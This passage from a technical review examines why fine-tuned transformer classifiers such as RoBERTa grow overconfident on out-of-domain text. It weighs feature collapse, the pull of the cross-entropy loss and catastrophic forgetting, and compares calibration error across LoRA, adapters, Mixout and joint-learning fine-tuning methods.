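with L₁ above zero. The lower limit stops different inputs from sharing the same features, and the upper limit stops trivial changes from moving an input a long way. SNGP approximates this with residual connections, in which each layer adds a change to its input instead of replacing it, and with spectral normalisation, which caps how far that change can stretch differences. If the cap is c, with c below 1, two inputs remain at least (1 − c) times as far apart after the layer as before it. The guarantee weakens with depth: with c = 0.5 and 12 layers, it is only 1/4,096 of the original distance, although typical distances may survive much better.

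Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers by testing how well the models' uncertainty separated photographs of objects from pictures of house numbers. The constraint raised the AUROC from 49.8%, no better than guessing, to 95.9% for one type of Gaussian process model, and from 87.6% to 95.8% for another. Accuracy was between 93.6% and 95.7% throughout, so the collapse could not be detected from accuracy alone.

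This is limited evidence about BERT for two reasons. The constrained and unconstrained models had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference in their results. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also show that the training objective of these Gaussian process models itself encourages collapse, which is not evidence about classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirmed that the distance constraints reduce collapse, but attributed most of the benefit to residual connections. BERT and RoBERTa lack the cap on stretching, but they have residual connections in every layer, so they may be less prone to complete collapse than the networks in the early demonstrations.

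He et al. report that fine-tuning on Quora made texts from different domains harder to tell apart in the features. However, separate features are not enough to prevent overconfidence. When He et al. added a masked language modelling loss on the task's own text to fine-tuning, outliers stood clearly apart in the features, yet the model remained more confident on them than a similar model that used Wikipedia text for the added loss. This result is predicted by Liu et al.'s argument that an ordinary last layer ignores distance even when the features preserve it, so a model needs both a distance-preserving network and a distance-aware output.

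Making a model distance aware helps in practice. Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to a BERT model that sorts requests to a chatbot, including requests that fit none of its categories. They report that its calibration and its detection of those requests were competitive with an ensemble of separately trained networks, with about as much computation as a single network. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which extends that work, found that the method kept the accuracy of an ordinary network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single model, but notes that it misses one source of uncertainty, the disagreement between different networks that fit the data equally well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also found that SNGP was properly uncertain in a region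 with no training data after training on 1,000 points, but not after training on a million.

Overconfidence falls when models take distance into account, so ignoring distance contributes to the problem. These results don't establish that it is the main cause in any particular model.

### The pull of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy goes on rewarding a larger logit gap after an example is already right. With two labels, let m be the correct label's lead over the other one. The loss and its slope are

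L = log(1 + exp(−m)) and dL/dm = −(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the correct label. Training therefore pushes m upwards with a force of 1 − p.

| Lead m | Probability of correct label | Loss | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The push toward higher confidence weakens during training but never reaches zero. If a model classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last-layer weights and biases by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

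The model applies the same last-layer weights to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an outlier has a gap of 1 between its two classes' logits, which gives a confidence of 73%. If training triples those weights to fit the Quora pairs slightly better, the outlier's gap becomes 3 and its confidence 95%, even though the model never trained on it. This is consistent with the steady rise in confidence that He and colleagues saw on Quora pairs, tweets and Wikipedia text.

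The same loss also contains a correction. If a model gives a group of training examples the same confidence p and is right on a share r of them, its average loss on the group is

−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = r. Mistakes on training examples therefore hold confidence down to the right level. The correction fails when a model has memorised its training examples, because it makes almost no mistakes on them but still makes some on new text. It has nothing to work on at all with outliers, since the training data contain none. A model can thus be nearly calibrated on new Quora pairs while its confidence on Wikipedia text goes wherever the shared weights take it.

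Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, counteracts the pressure, and Hein and colleagues call it a well-known way to reduce overconfidence. It was too weak to matter in the Quora study by He and colleagues, which used a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 to zero over about 34,000 updates. With those settings, decay alone would shrink a weight by less than 2% over the whole run.

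The training loss pushes confidence up, but this doesn't explain which inputs end up with the highest confidence. In a two-label model, scaling every gap between the two labels' logits by the same factor, as a change of temperature does, never changes which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. The model was already more confident on the Wikipedia text than on the Quora pairs early in training, so the loss could have pushed both towards 100% without having created the difference.

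### Evidence for a drift towards caution

Kang and colleagues found nearly the reverse of what these explanations suggest. Across eight datasets, the average distance between the networks' predictions and the class frequencies of the training data generally shrank as the inputs grew less familiar. They measured unfamiliarity by training a small classifier to tell each test set from the training set. The classifier scores 0.5 if it can't tell them apart and 1 if it always can, so a higher score means less familiar inputs.

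Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix, which training tunes to a small number of directions in which familiar inputs vary. A smaller share of an unfamiliar input's length lies along those directions, so the product is smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constants, which they found to be close to the class frequencies.

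If a paraphrase model's constant terms alone give "not a paraphrase" a probability of 63%, which is that label's share of the Quora data, the logit gap between the two labels is 0.53. A pair whose features add 5 to the gap gets a confidence of 99.6%. An unfamiliar input whose features add only 0.5 gets 74%, and one whose features add nothing gets 63%.

Kang and colleagues support the account with measurements on image networks and a proof for simplified ReLU networks in which each layer becomes tuned to almost a single direction. Layer normalisation doesn't seem to prevent the drift, since small image networks behaved similarly with and without it. It fixes the overall length of a layer's features, but not how much of that length lies along the directions the next layer uses.

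The evidence for text is much weaker. It comes from one experiment with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and tested on reviews by other customers. To make the shift larger, the test set was limited to new reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would have moved the predictions towards the class frequencies even if the new customers wrote exactly like the old ones. The study also didn't include outliers, since every test input still had a right label.

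### Can the drift and the Quora result both be right?

Part of the conflict disappears because a network can become less confident on unfamiliar inputs and still be badly overconfident. Hein and colleagues' ordinary ten-label classifier averaged 94.9% confidence on new photographs of familiar objects and between 73.8% and 80.0% on four sets of unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues would expect that drop, but confidence was still at least 63 percentage points above the 10% that an even split would give. The RoBERTa sentiment models in the earlier tests by Hendrycks and colleagues were also usually less confident on unfamiliar text, though not reliably enough to catch most of it without many false alarms.

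The Quora model is a true exception. Its confidence rose to nearly 100% on Wikipedia text, whereas a drift towards class frequencies would have lowered it to about 63%.

Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions that suggest a reason. When they added speckled noise to photographs of faces, a network that estimated people's ages produced larger features instead of smaller ones and predicted higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Pictures of digits deliberately altered to mislead a network also produced larger features than normal pictures did. In both cases, a strange input strongly activated something the network used for its task.

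Wikipedia text could also make a paraphrase model overconfident. If the model received the passages in pairs, two passages with few words in common would be an extreme case of the mismatch that marks non-paraphrases in the Quora data. The model could then label them "not a paraphrase" with more confidence than it has on any ordinary pair of questions. This is an inference, but it would explain the contrast with topic and sentiment classifiers, which have no label for mismatched text.

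Another possible reason is that RoBERTa was pre-trained on Wikipedia, so its representations of such text may be as strong as those of Quora questions, leaving little shrinkage to cause a drift. But roughly the same should apply to the news and newsgroup articles in other tests, and RoBERTa was less confident on those.

The model's constants might also cause overconfidence. In Kang and colleagues' theory, the final constant depends on the training examples closest to the boundary between the labels. It matches the class frequencies only if those examples have the same balance of labels as the rest. If the Quora model's constants strongly favoured one label, the model would be confident on any input whose features contributed little to its output.

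Of these explanations, a strong signal for "not a paraphrase" seems the most likely, with the cross-entropy loss then pushing the confidence towards 100%. Simple measurements on the fine-tuned model could show which explanation is correct.

| Measurement on Wikipedia text | Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | Almost always "not a paraphrase" | Strong mismatch signal, or skewed constants |
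| Features' contribution to the logit gap | Larger than for Quora pairs | Strong mismatch signal |
| Features' contribution to the logit gap | Close to zero | Skewed constants |
| Distance to the nearest Quora pair in the features | Small | Feature collapse |
| Distance to the nearest Quora pair in the features | Large | An output layer that ignores distance |

Running the model on a pair of empty strings would also check the constants. With the code he and his colleagues have published, repeating their fine-tuning takes about an hour on one graphics processor, and the measurements need no new labels.

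## The argument that pre-trained features carry the missing uncertainty

He and colleagues blame the Quora model's overconfidence on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. Their argument has four premises:

1. The pre-trained model is well calibrated on text from many domains.
2. Its features keep texts from different domains apart.
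3. Fine-tuning destroys that separation.
4. The damage makes the model overconfident on out-of-domain inputs and outliers.

Proponents of this argument conclude that a model will be better calibrated if it keeps more of its pre-trained features. This could be true even if those features don't carry the missing uncertainty, because a method that protects them may also lower confidence in some other way.

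### Confidence about hidden words

Before fine-tuning, the model has no output for judging paraphrases, so He and colleagues tested its calibration on masked language modelling. They hid 15%, 30% or 50% of the words in WikiText-103 and in the six task datasets, and RoBERTa predicted the missing words. Its confidence is the probability it gives its top choice, which is correct if it matches the original word. The table gives the ECE in percentage points. For comparison, the last column gives the ECE of their fully fine-tuned models on the tasks themselves.

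| Text | 15% hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Fine-tuned model on its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 | None |
| SNLI (in-domain) | 2.99 | 3.65 | 5.80 | 2.21 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 | 4.06 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 | 2.44 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 | 10.09 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 5.67 | 5.86 | 6.88 | 1.38 |
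| HellaSwag (out-of-domain) | 3.18 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 8.80 |

The pre-trained model is fairly well calibrated on most of these texts, not only on Wikipedia. With 15% of the words hidden, its ECE was lower on three of the task datasets than on WikiText. Hiding half the words added only 0.4 points to the ECE on WikiText, but nearly doubled it on SNLI and more than doubled it on MNLI. Hiding more words therefore raises the model's calibration error least on text from its own pre-training.

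A change of domain also harms the calibration of word predictions less than that of task predictions. From Quora to Twitter, the ECE rises 1.8-fold for predicting hidden words and 4.1-fold for detecting paraphrases. From SWAG to HellaSwag, it falls for hidden words and rises sixfold on the task. This second contrast is weaker evidence, because HellaSwag uses endings chosen to fool a classifier, which need not make individual words harder to predict.

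Good calibration on words does not guarantee good calibration on task labels, because fine-tuning discards the output layer that turned features into word probabilities and trains a new one for the labels. The table reports the calibration of the encoder and the old layer together. The new layer's calibration has to be learned from the labelled data.

The two output layers also differ in how low their confidence can go. When a model chooses among tens of thousands of words, a confidence close to zero can indicate near-total uncertainty, but when it chooses between two labels, its confidence can't go below 50%.

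A more serious limitation is that every hidden word has a right answer, even in a Wikipedia passage. The passages are outliers for paraphrase detection but ordinary inputs for word prediction, so the experiment can't show how the pre-trained model behaves when no answer is right, which is when the Quora model was most confident.

The Twitter results also fit the argument poorly. At every level of masking, the pre-trained model had its highest ECE on TwitterPPDB, the out-of-domain dataset in the paraphrase study. With half the words masked, its ECE there was about the same as the fine-tuned model's on paraphrases. The two figures come from different tasks, but they give little reason to think that the pre-trained model had well-calibrated uncertainty about tweets that fine-tuning then destroyed.

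### Distances between domains

He and colleagues rely on plots to support the claim that pre-trained features keep domains apart. They ran texts from several datasets through the model before and after fine-tuning on Quora, and plotted each text's features as a point in two dimensions. The domains form separate groups before fine-tuning and are much harder to tell apart afterwards.

The pictures come from t-SNE, which reduces hundreds of dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours close. It doesn't preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them, and the result can change with the settings. Two groups that overlap in a picture may be easy to separate in the original 768 dimensions. The pictures are a reasonable illustration, but they don't measure how much separation fine-tuning removes.

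Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, supply the missing measurements for a different set of tasks. They used RoBERTa without any fine-tuning and flagged a text as unfamiliar if its features lay far from those of the familiar texts. They measured the distance in two ways. One is the distance to the nearest familiar text, after scaling all feature vectors to length 1. The other is the Mahalanobis distance,

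min over labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where h is the text's feature vector, μ_c is the average vector for label c, and Σ describes how the familiar vectors spread. Dividing by the spread makes a deviation count for more in a direction where familiar texts hardly vary.

The method worked almost perfectly when 20 Newsgroups was the familiar text. Uppaal and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of newsgroup articles passed. At that threshold, the method let through no texts from six of the seven other datasets and at most 2% of the film reviews from the seventh, IMDB. The best fine-tuned model they tried let through 24.8% of the texts from RTE, one of those six.

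Some of this success may come from superficial differences. Newsgroup articles often run to several paragraphs, while most of the other datasets consist of captions, headlines, chatbot requests and single sentences. IMDB has the longest texts of the seven, and it was the only one the method didn't separate perfectly. A detector based on length alone might have done well on the other six.

The pre-trained features were much less useful for detecting unseen classes. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by topic, treating some topics as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 81.6% with the nearest neighbour and 55.0%, barely better than guessing, with the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning with a loss that draws texts with the same label together raised these to 92.5% and 87.7%, and fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy gave results about as high.

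Pre-trained features thus indicate where a text comes from much better than whether any of the labels fits it. When a paraphrase model receives Wikipedia passages, the text is both from a new source and outside the task. IMDB and SST-2, however, are different collections of film reviews with the same two labels. The Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUROC of 99.6%, so lowering confidence in proportion to that distance could make a good classifier underconfident.

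Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that their method rejects all unfamiliar text, including text the model could have classified correctly. A useful measure of uncertainty about the label would have to predict wrong answers, but they did not test whether distance does.

### How much fine-tuning destroys

Uppaal and colleagues also tracked the distances during ten epochs of fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for fine-tuning with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

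| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6% | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| News, some topics | News, other topics | 55.0% | 82.9% | 88.7% |

Fine-tuning made other domains harder to detect and unseen topics easier. Only part of the domain information was lost. After ten epochs the AUROC was 94.5%, so the distance still usually ranked RTE texts as less familiar than newsgroup articles. The practical effect was larger than a reader might expect from that AUROC, because at a threshold that accepts 95% of newsgroup articles, the share of RTE texts accepted rose from zero to 28.5%.

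Measurements of the features' geometry suggest why. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup articles formed one tight cluster. The average angle between the centres of two topics was 1.5 degrees, and the average article lay 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic. One epoch of fine-tuning moved the topic centres about 90 degrees apart and increased the average article's distance from its own centre to roughly 20 degrees. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar text then tends to fall between the topic clusters, where it is harder to distinguish than it was outside a single tight cluster.

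Throughout the ten epochs, RTE texts remained on average between 26 and 30 degrees further from the nearest topic centre than newsgroup articles did, so those gaps do not reflect a complete collapse of the unfamiliar texts onto the familiar ones. This average difference in angle grew slightly even as the AUROC fell.

#### A theory of distorted features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer a mathematical account of what goes wrong. They analyse a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which B computes the features and v is the output layer. Every term in the gradient for B contains a training input as a factor. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, those terms vanish along it and

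(∇_B L) u = 0.

Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but leaves Bu unchanged. The output layer adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has already produced the ideal feature, h = x₁ + x₂, but the output layer initially multiplies it by v = 0.5. Every training input has x₂ = 0.

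- If only the output layer trains, v rises to 1 and the output is right for every input.
- If both layers train, the feature's weight on x₁, called b, rises along with v. With very small training steps, v² − b² stays at its starting value of −0.75. Training stops once vb = 1, which happens at v = 0.83 and b = 1.20. The output is then x₁ + 0.83x₂.

Both versions predict all the training data correctly. The fully fine-tuned version's predictions are 17% too low along x₂, even though its feature's weight on x₂ did not change.

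In the theory, the features of unfamiliar text survive fine-tuning, and the error comes from the mismatch between them and an output layer fitted to different features. He and colleagues instead propose that fine-tuning spoils those features. Real networks seem to lie between the two accounts. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an image network to recognise animals, the features of familiar images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, only 11% less.

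The theory does predict which training method is more accurate on unfamiliar images. Across ten image datasets that differed from the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy, while linear probing, which trains only the output layer, averaged 66.2%. On familiar images, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 85.1% compared with 82.9%. It was also more accurate on the two unfamiliar datasets that closely copied the original. Stopping full fine-tuning early didn't close the gap on unfamiliar images, even when Kumar and colleagues used those images to choose the stopping point.

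Their remedy trains the output layer first and then the whole network. In the animal experiment, this moved the features less than a tenth as far, and average accuracy on the ten unfamiliar datasets rose to 68.9%. All these results concern accuracy. A model that makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images is overconfident only if its confidence doesn't fall with its accuracy. The theory doesn't address confidence, because its network predicts a number.

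#### How little BERT changes

Studies of BERT itself have found that fine-tuning damages its features less than the word "forgetting" suggests. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers to recover eight kinds of linguistic information from BERT's features, such as parts of speech and the relations between words. Fine-tuning on MNLI lowered the scores by at most 2.2 points. An encoder with random weights scored between 6 and 41 points lower than BERT, so the classifiers' scores depended partly on what BERT had learned in pre-training.

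They also compared how the features were arranged before and after fine-tuning. They computed the similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the arrangement had not changed. For Wikipedia sentences, the correlation was still 0.84 in the MNLI model's second-to-last layer. The features changed considerably more on MNLI's own sentences, which agrees with the theory of distorted features.

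Merchant and colleagues describe the Wikipedia sentences as out-of-domain, but BERT was also pre-trained on Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for text that is new to the encoder, such as tweets. Wikipedia is still the right text to examine for the Quora study, because He and colleagues used it for their outliers. If fine-tuning on Quora changes RoBERTa as little as fine-tuning on MNLI changes BERT, RoBERTa keeps most of its features for Wikipedia text, yet its confidence on such text still approaches 100%.

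The comparison has two weaknesses. The similarity scores cover individual tokens, while a classifier uses the marker at the front of the input. Fine-tuning also mostly changes the top layers, and the classification layer takes its input from the last one. A model could keep nearly all its linguistic knowledge in the lower layers and still lose domain information in the layer that affects confidence.

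Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, likewise found that fine-tuning moved the clusters for different labels apart but largely kept their relative positions. He et al. cite this work for the growing distance between texts with different labels, which fits their own pictures.

Zhou and Srikumar also compared the distances between label clusters in the training set with those in the test set, which may bear more directly on calibration. Before they fine-tuned a small BERT model to classify the functions of prepositions, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.82. Afterwards it was 0.44, so the test examples matched the pattern of the training examples less closely. A classification layer fitted to the training pattern could therefore be too confident on new text, even from the same source. Zhou and Srikumar didn't measure confidence, however,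 and accuracy fell in only one of their tests.

Forgetting can be more severe in other settings. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examined a text-generating model with about a billion parameters. It found that larger changes to the weights made the model lose more of its earlier abilities, and that longer pre-training made it more vulnerable to such changes. A 2020 finding about BERT may therefore not carry over to newer models. However, the 2025 study measured abilities rather than calibration.

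#### Good features with biased logits

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, describe a loss of accuracy that resembles catastrophic forgetting but mostly has another cause. They fine-tuned image classifiers on only some of the classes the models already recognised, in a new style such as sketches. On two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, average accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

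To test whether the features had deteriorated, they ignored the output layer and assigned each image to the class whose average features were nearest. With this method, accuracy on the classes missing from the fine-tuning data rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after, so the features had improved even for those classes.

The fault was that fine-tuning had lowered the missing classes' logits relative to the others, because no training image belonged to those classes. Adding the same constant to all the missing classes' logits raised accuracy on those classes from 3.5% to 47.6%, but lowered it somewhat on the fine-tuned classes. Mai and colleagues chose that constant using the test images. Two methods of estimating it without any images of the missing classes gave accuracies of 30.5% and 54.0% on those classes.

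This result doesn't transfer directly to the Quora model. The image classifiers already had labels for the missing classes, but a paraphrase model has never had a label for Wikipedia passages, so there is no neglected logit for them to raise. The features also improved less reliably with Adam, the family of training methods He and colleagues used, unless the learning rate was small. Still, the study shows that a model can lose an ability almost completely without losing the features behind it, so a sharp change in the outputs is weak evidence of damage to the features.

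He and colleagues say that fine-tuned models lose their calibration on words because of forgetting, but they report masked-word results only for the pre-trained model. They could have tested for forgetting more directly by measuring the masked-word ECE again after fine-tuning. A fair test would require freezing the fine-tuned encoder and training a new word-prediction layer on top of it, since the old layer was trained on the pre-trained encoder's features. If the new layer were well calibrated on tweets and Wikipedia text, the fine-tuned encoder would still have the information the pre-trained model used to assign confidence to its word predictions.

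Fine-tuning rearranges the features and weakens the separation between domains, but does not destroy it. Much of the information remains, and the features get better for unseen classes.

### Whether the damage causes the overconfidence

Even if fine-tuning had erased all domain information, the erasure might not have caused the overconfidence. Fine-tuning changes the features, adds a new output layer and pushes the logits apart at the same time, and any of these could raise confidence on Wikipedia text. There is also no confidence score from before fine-tuning to compare with, because the pre-trained model doesn't produce one for "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase".

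Larger weights in the output layer widen the gaps between the logits, so confidence can rise without any change in the features. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) applied the two-stage remedy, which trains the output layer first and then the whole network, to language models. The first stage enlarged the output layer's weights, which kept the features closer to their pre-trained state but could worsen calibration. Temperature scaling corrected the calibration problem.

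The reverse also happens. In Uppaal and colleagues' results, distance became less useful for detecting other domains between the first and tenth epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, while confidence became more useful. The AUROC of confidence rose from 75.7% to 83.3% for RTE and from 69.9% to 78.1% for SST-2. The same happened with the other two training methods they tried. If the loss of domain information controlled confidence on unfamiliar text, both measures should have worsened together.

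These models may have become more confident on all texts while ranking them better, so this is compatible with growing overconfidence. But the results show that confidence didn't simply reflect the domain information in the features, and distance was the better detector throughout.

An ordinary classification layer isn't trained to use that information, because it doesn't help predict a label. Merchant et al. draw a similar distinction for grammar, which stays in BERT's features even when the model's predictions don't seem to depend on it. He et al. give another example in the model that kept outliers clearly apart in its features but still gave them higher confidence than a similar model did.

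The timing of the overconfidence also doesn't show whether forgetting causes it. The Quora model was more confident on Wikipedia text than on Quora questions from early in training, which would count against forgetting as the cause if forgetting built up slowly. But for RTE, about 70% of the ten-epoch decline in the table above had happened by the end of the first epoch, so forgetting may happen early enough to explain the overconfidence.

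To test the causal claim, an experiment would have to change the domain information and keep everything else about the classifier the same. Three tests nearly do this, and none requires new labels.

| Test | Result if the argument is right | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions that separate Quora from Wikipedia in the pre-trained features, then train an output layer | Confidence on Wikipedia text is higher than without the removal | Confidence is about the same |
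| Give the fully fine-tuned features an output layer that responds to distance | Wikipedia text still gets high confidence | Its confidence falls sharply |
| Compare models with equal accuracy and equal average confidence on Quora, but different amounts of domain information | Models with less information are more confident on Wikipedia text | The two are unrelated |

Removing the directions is the most informative test because it damages the features in only one way. If output layers trained on the intact and the damaged pre-trained features are equally confident on Wikipedia text, the one trained on intact features wasn't using the domain information, so losing that information can't be what makes a classifier overconfident.

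Matching the models' accuracy and confidence on Quora is necessary because methods that protect the features usually limit how well a model learns its task. Freezing the encoder protects the features completely. But when Uppaal and colleagues did this on 20 Newsgroups, accuracy reached only about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A model that has learned the task so poorly is likely to be less confident on every kind of text, whatever its features contain.

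## What happens when fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained features

If forgetting makes fine-tuned models overconfident, a model that forgets less should be better calibrated. He et al. tested this with RoBERTa on all three of their tasks, comparing full fine-tuning with seven methods that keep a model close to its pre-trained state. Other researchers had designed most of these methods for different purposes, such as training fewer weights or making fine-tuning more stable.

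### Limiting changes to the weights

Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning all freeze the pre-trained encoder and train only the classification layer and a small number of added weights.

An adapter is a small network that follows each sub-layer of the encoder. It compresses the 768 numbers for a token into a shorter list, expands them again and adds the result to the original numbers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, instead corrects the weight matrices of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. It replaces a matrix W₀ with

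W = W₀ + sBA,

where s is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices whose product starts at zero. If W₀ is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Prefix tuning leaves the matrices alone and adds trained vectors to each attention layer, which the layer treats like extra tokens in front of the text.

Methods such as LoRA keep the pre-trained weights but not necessarily the pre-trained features. Removing LoRA's low-rank update, BA, restores the original encoder exactly, but while the update is in place, it changes the features that reach the classification layer.

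Pre-trained weight decay and Mixout let every weight train but pull it back towards its starting value. Ordinary weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which draws the weights w towards zero. The pre-trained version adds

(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

where w₀ is the pre-trained weights, so the pull grows as the model moves away from them. Mixout works at random. At each training step it temporarily swaps each weight for its pre-trained value with probability p. He and colleagues settled on p = 0.9 for every task, so at a typical step only a tenth of the weights had the values they had learned in fine-tuning.

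### Training on masked words at the same time

Joint learning restricts what the model does instead of its weights. During fine-tuning, the model also goes on predicting masked words, so its features have to remain useful for that. Every update combines labelled examples with unlabelled text, and both parts of the loss change the same encoder. In full, the loss is

L = α Σᵢ KL(p₀(xᵢ | visible text) ‖ p(xᵢ | visible text)) − log q(y | x) + β‖f(x)‖,

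averaged over the examples, with i running over the masked positions.

- KL(p₀ ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities for a hidden word have moved from those of the original pre-trained model, p₀. It is zero when the two agree, and α sets how much it counts.
- −log q(y | x) is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled task.
- β‖f(x)‖ penalises large features on the labelled examples. It draws features towards zero, not towards their pre-trained values, and He and colleagues compare its effect to temperature scaling.

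Distillation trains a model on another model's probabilities. Without it, the KL term is replaced by the ordinary masked language modelling loss, in which only the original word counts as right. If the word after "my dog is" is hidden, for example, the pre-trained model might give "hairy" a probability of 10% and spread the rest over dozens of other words. Distillation trains the fine-tuned model to keep all of these probabilities.

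The unlabelled text can come from any source. JL-D uses the task's own text, such as the Quora questions, and JL-P uses WikiText-103, part of RoBERTa's pre-training text. Joint learning takes up to twice as long as full fine-tuning, and Mixout takes up to 2.4 times as long. The methods that freeze the encoder take no longer than full fine-tuning.

### Accuracy and calibration error

Each cell gives accuracy in per cent and then ECE in percentage points, averaged over five runs. JL-D is the version without distillation, and JL-P is the version with it.

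| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.9 / 2.21 | 79.9 / 4.06 | 91.3 / 2.44 | 86.2 / 10.09 | 84.0 / 1.38 | 43.0 / 8.80 |
| Adapters | 91.3 / 1.32 | 79.2 / 1.98 | 90.2 / 1.37 | 85.6 / 9.84 | 82.4 / 3.25 | 43.9 / 11.13 |
| LoRA | 89.9 / 1.28 | 77.5 / 1.70 | 88.5 / 1.05 | 85.5 / 8.55 | 80.0 / 5.12 | 43.2 / 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 89.1 / 1.68 | 76.1 / 1.53 | 87.7 / 1.46 | 85.3 / 8.02 | 80.7 / 4.20 | 42.9 / 5.76 |
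| Pre-trained weight decay | 91.1 / 1.71 | 78.4 / 0.87 | 90.0 / 1.25 | 85.3 / 8.01 | 84.2 / 1.29 | 42.7 / 8.21 |
| Mixout | 90.7 / 1.70 | 78.8 / 1.14 | 89.8 / 1.17 | 83.7 / 5.75 | 83.2 / 0.78 | 45.2 / 7.52 |
| JL-D | 92.0 / 0.67 | 79.9 / 1.26 | 90.4 / 0.57 | 86.7 / 6.49 | 84.5 / 0.91 | 43.8 / 7.64 |
| JL-P | 91.7 / 1.09 | 79.4 / 1.20 | 90.5 / 0.91 | 86.5 / 1.27 | 83.5 / 1.94 | 44.8 / 5.23 |

The prediction mostly holds. Out of domain, the seven methods had a lower ECE than full fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was adapters on HellaSwag, which had an ECE of 11.13, compared with 8.80 for full fine-tuning. In domain, four of the seven did worse than full fine-tuning on SWAG, but all seven did better on SNLI and QQP.

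Many of the gains are no larger than those from fitting a single temperature. Desai and Durrett fitted a temperature on Quora pairs, which lowered the ECE of their fully fine-tuned RoBERTa on tweets to 7.9 points without reducing accuracy. Adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning and pre-trained weight decay all had a slightly higher ECE on tweets, and they lowered accuracy on Quora by 1.1 to 3.6 points. On MNLI, a temperature fitted in domain lowered the ECE to 1.5, in the middle of the range for the seven methods.

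JL-P was less confident on the tweets than on the Quora pairs, and it also made more mistakes on the tweets. A temperature can't produce this drop in confidence. JL-P's ECE was low on both datasets, and mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its mean confidence must have been between 89.6% and 91.4% on the Quora pairs and between 85.2% and 87.8% on the tweets. LoRA's mean confidence was at most 89.6% on Quora, but about 94% on the tweets if its calibration error there was all overconfidence.

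LoRA halved ECE on HellaSwag, from 8.80 to 4.38, but nearly quadrupled it on SWAG. This could happen if LoRA made the model less confident on all inputs, leaving it underconfident on SWAG, the in-domain data, and less overconfident on HellaSwag. The table can't confirm this because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Adding label smoothing to JL-P lowered its ECE on HellaSwag further, to 1.62, but raised it to 2.21 on the tweets and 1.90 on MNLI.

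### Task text or pre-training text

He et al. conclude that pre-training text gives a lower out-of-domain ECE than task text on all three tasks. Their main comparison is between JL-P with distillation and JL-D without it. They also ran JL-P without distillation and JL-D with it.

| Out-of-domain ECE | JL-D, no distillation | JL-D, distillation | JL-P, no distillation | JL-P, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
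| MNLI | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| TwitterPPDB | 6.49 | 6.06 | 2.86 | 1.27 |
| HellaSwag | 7.64 | 10.08 | 7.64 | 5.23 |

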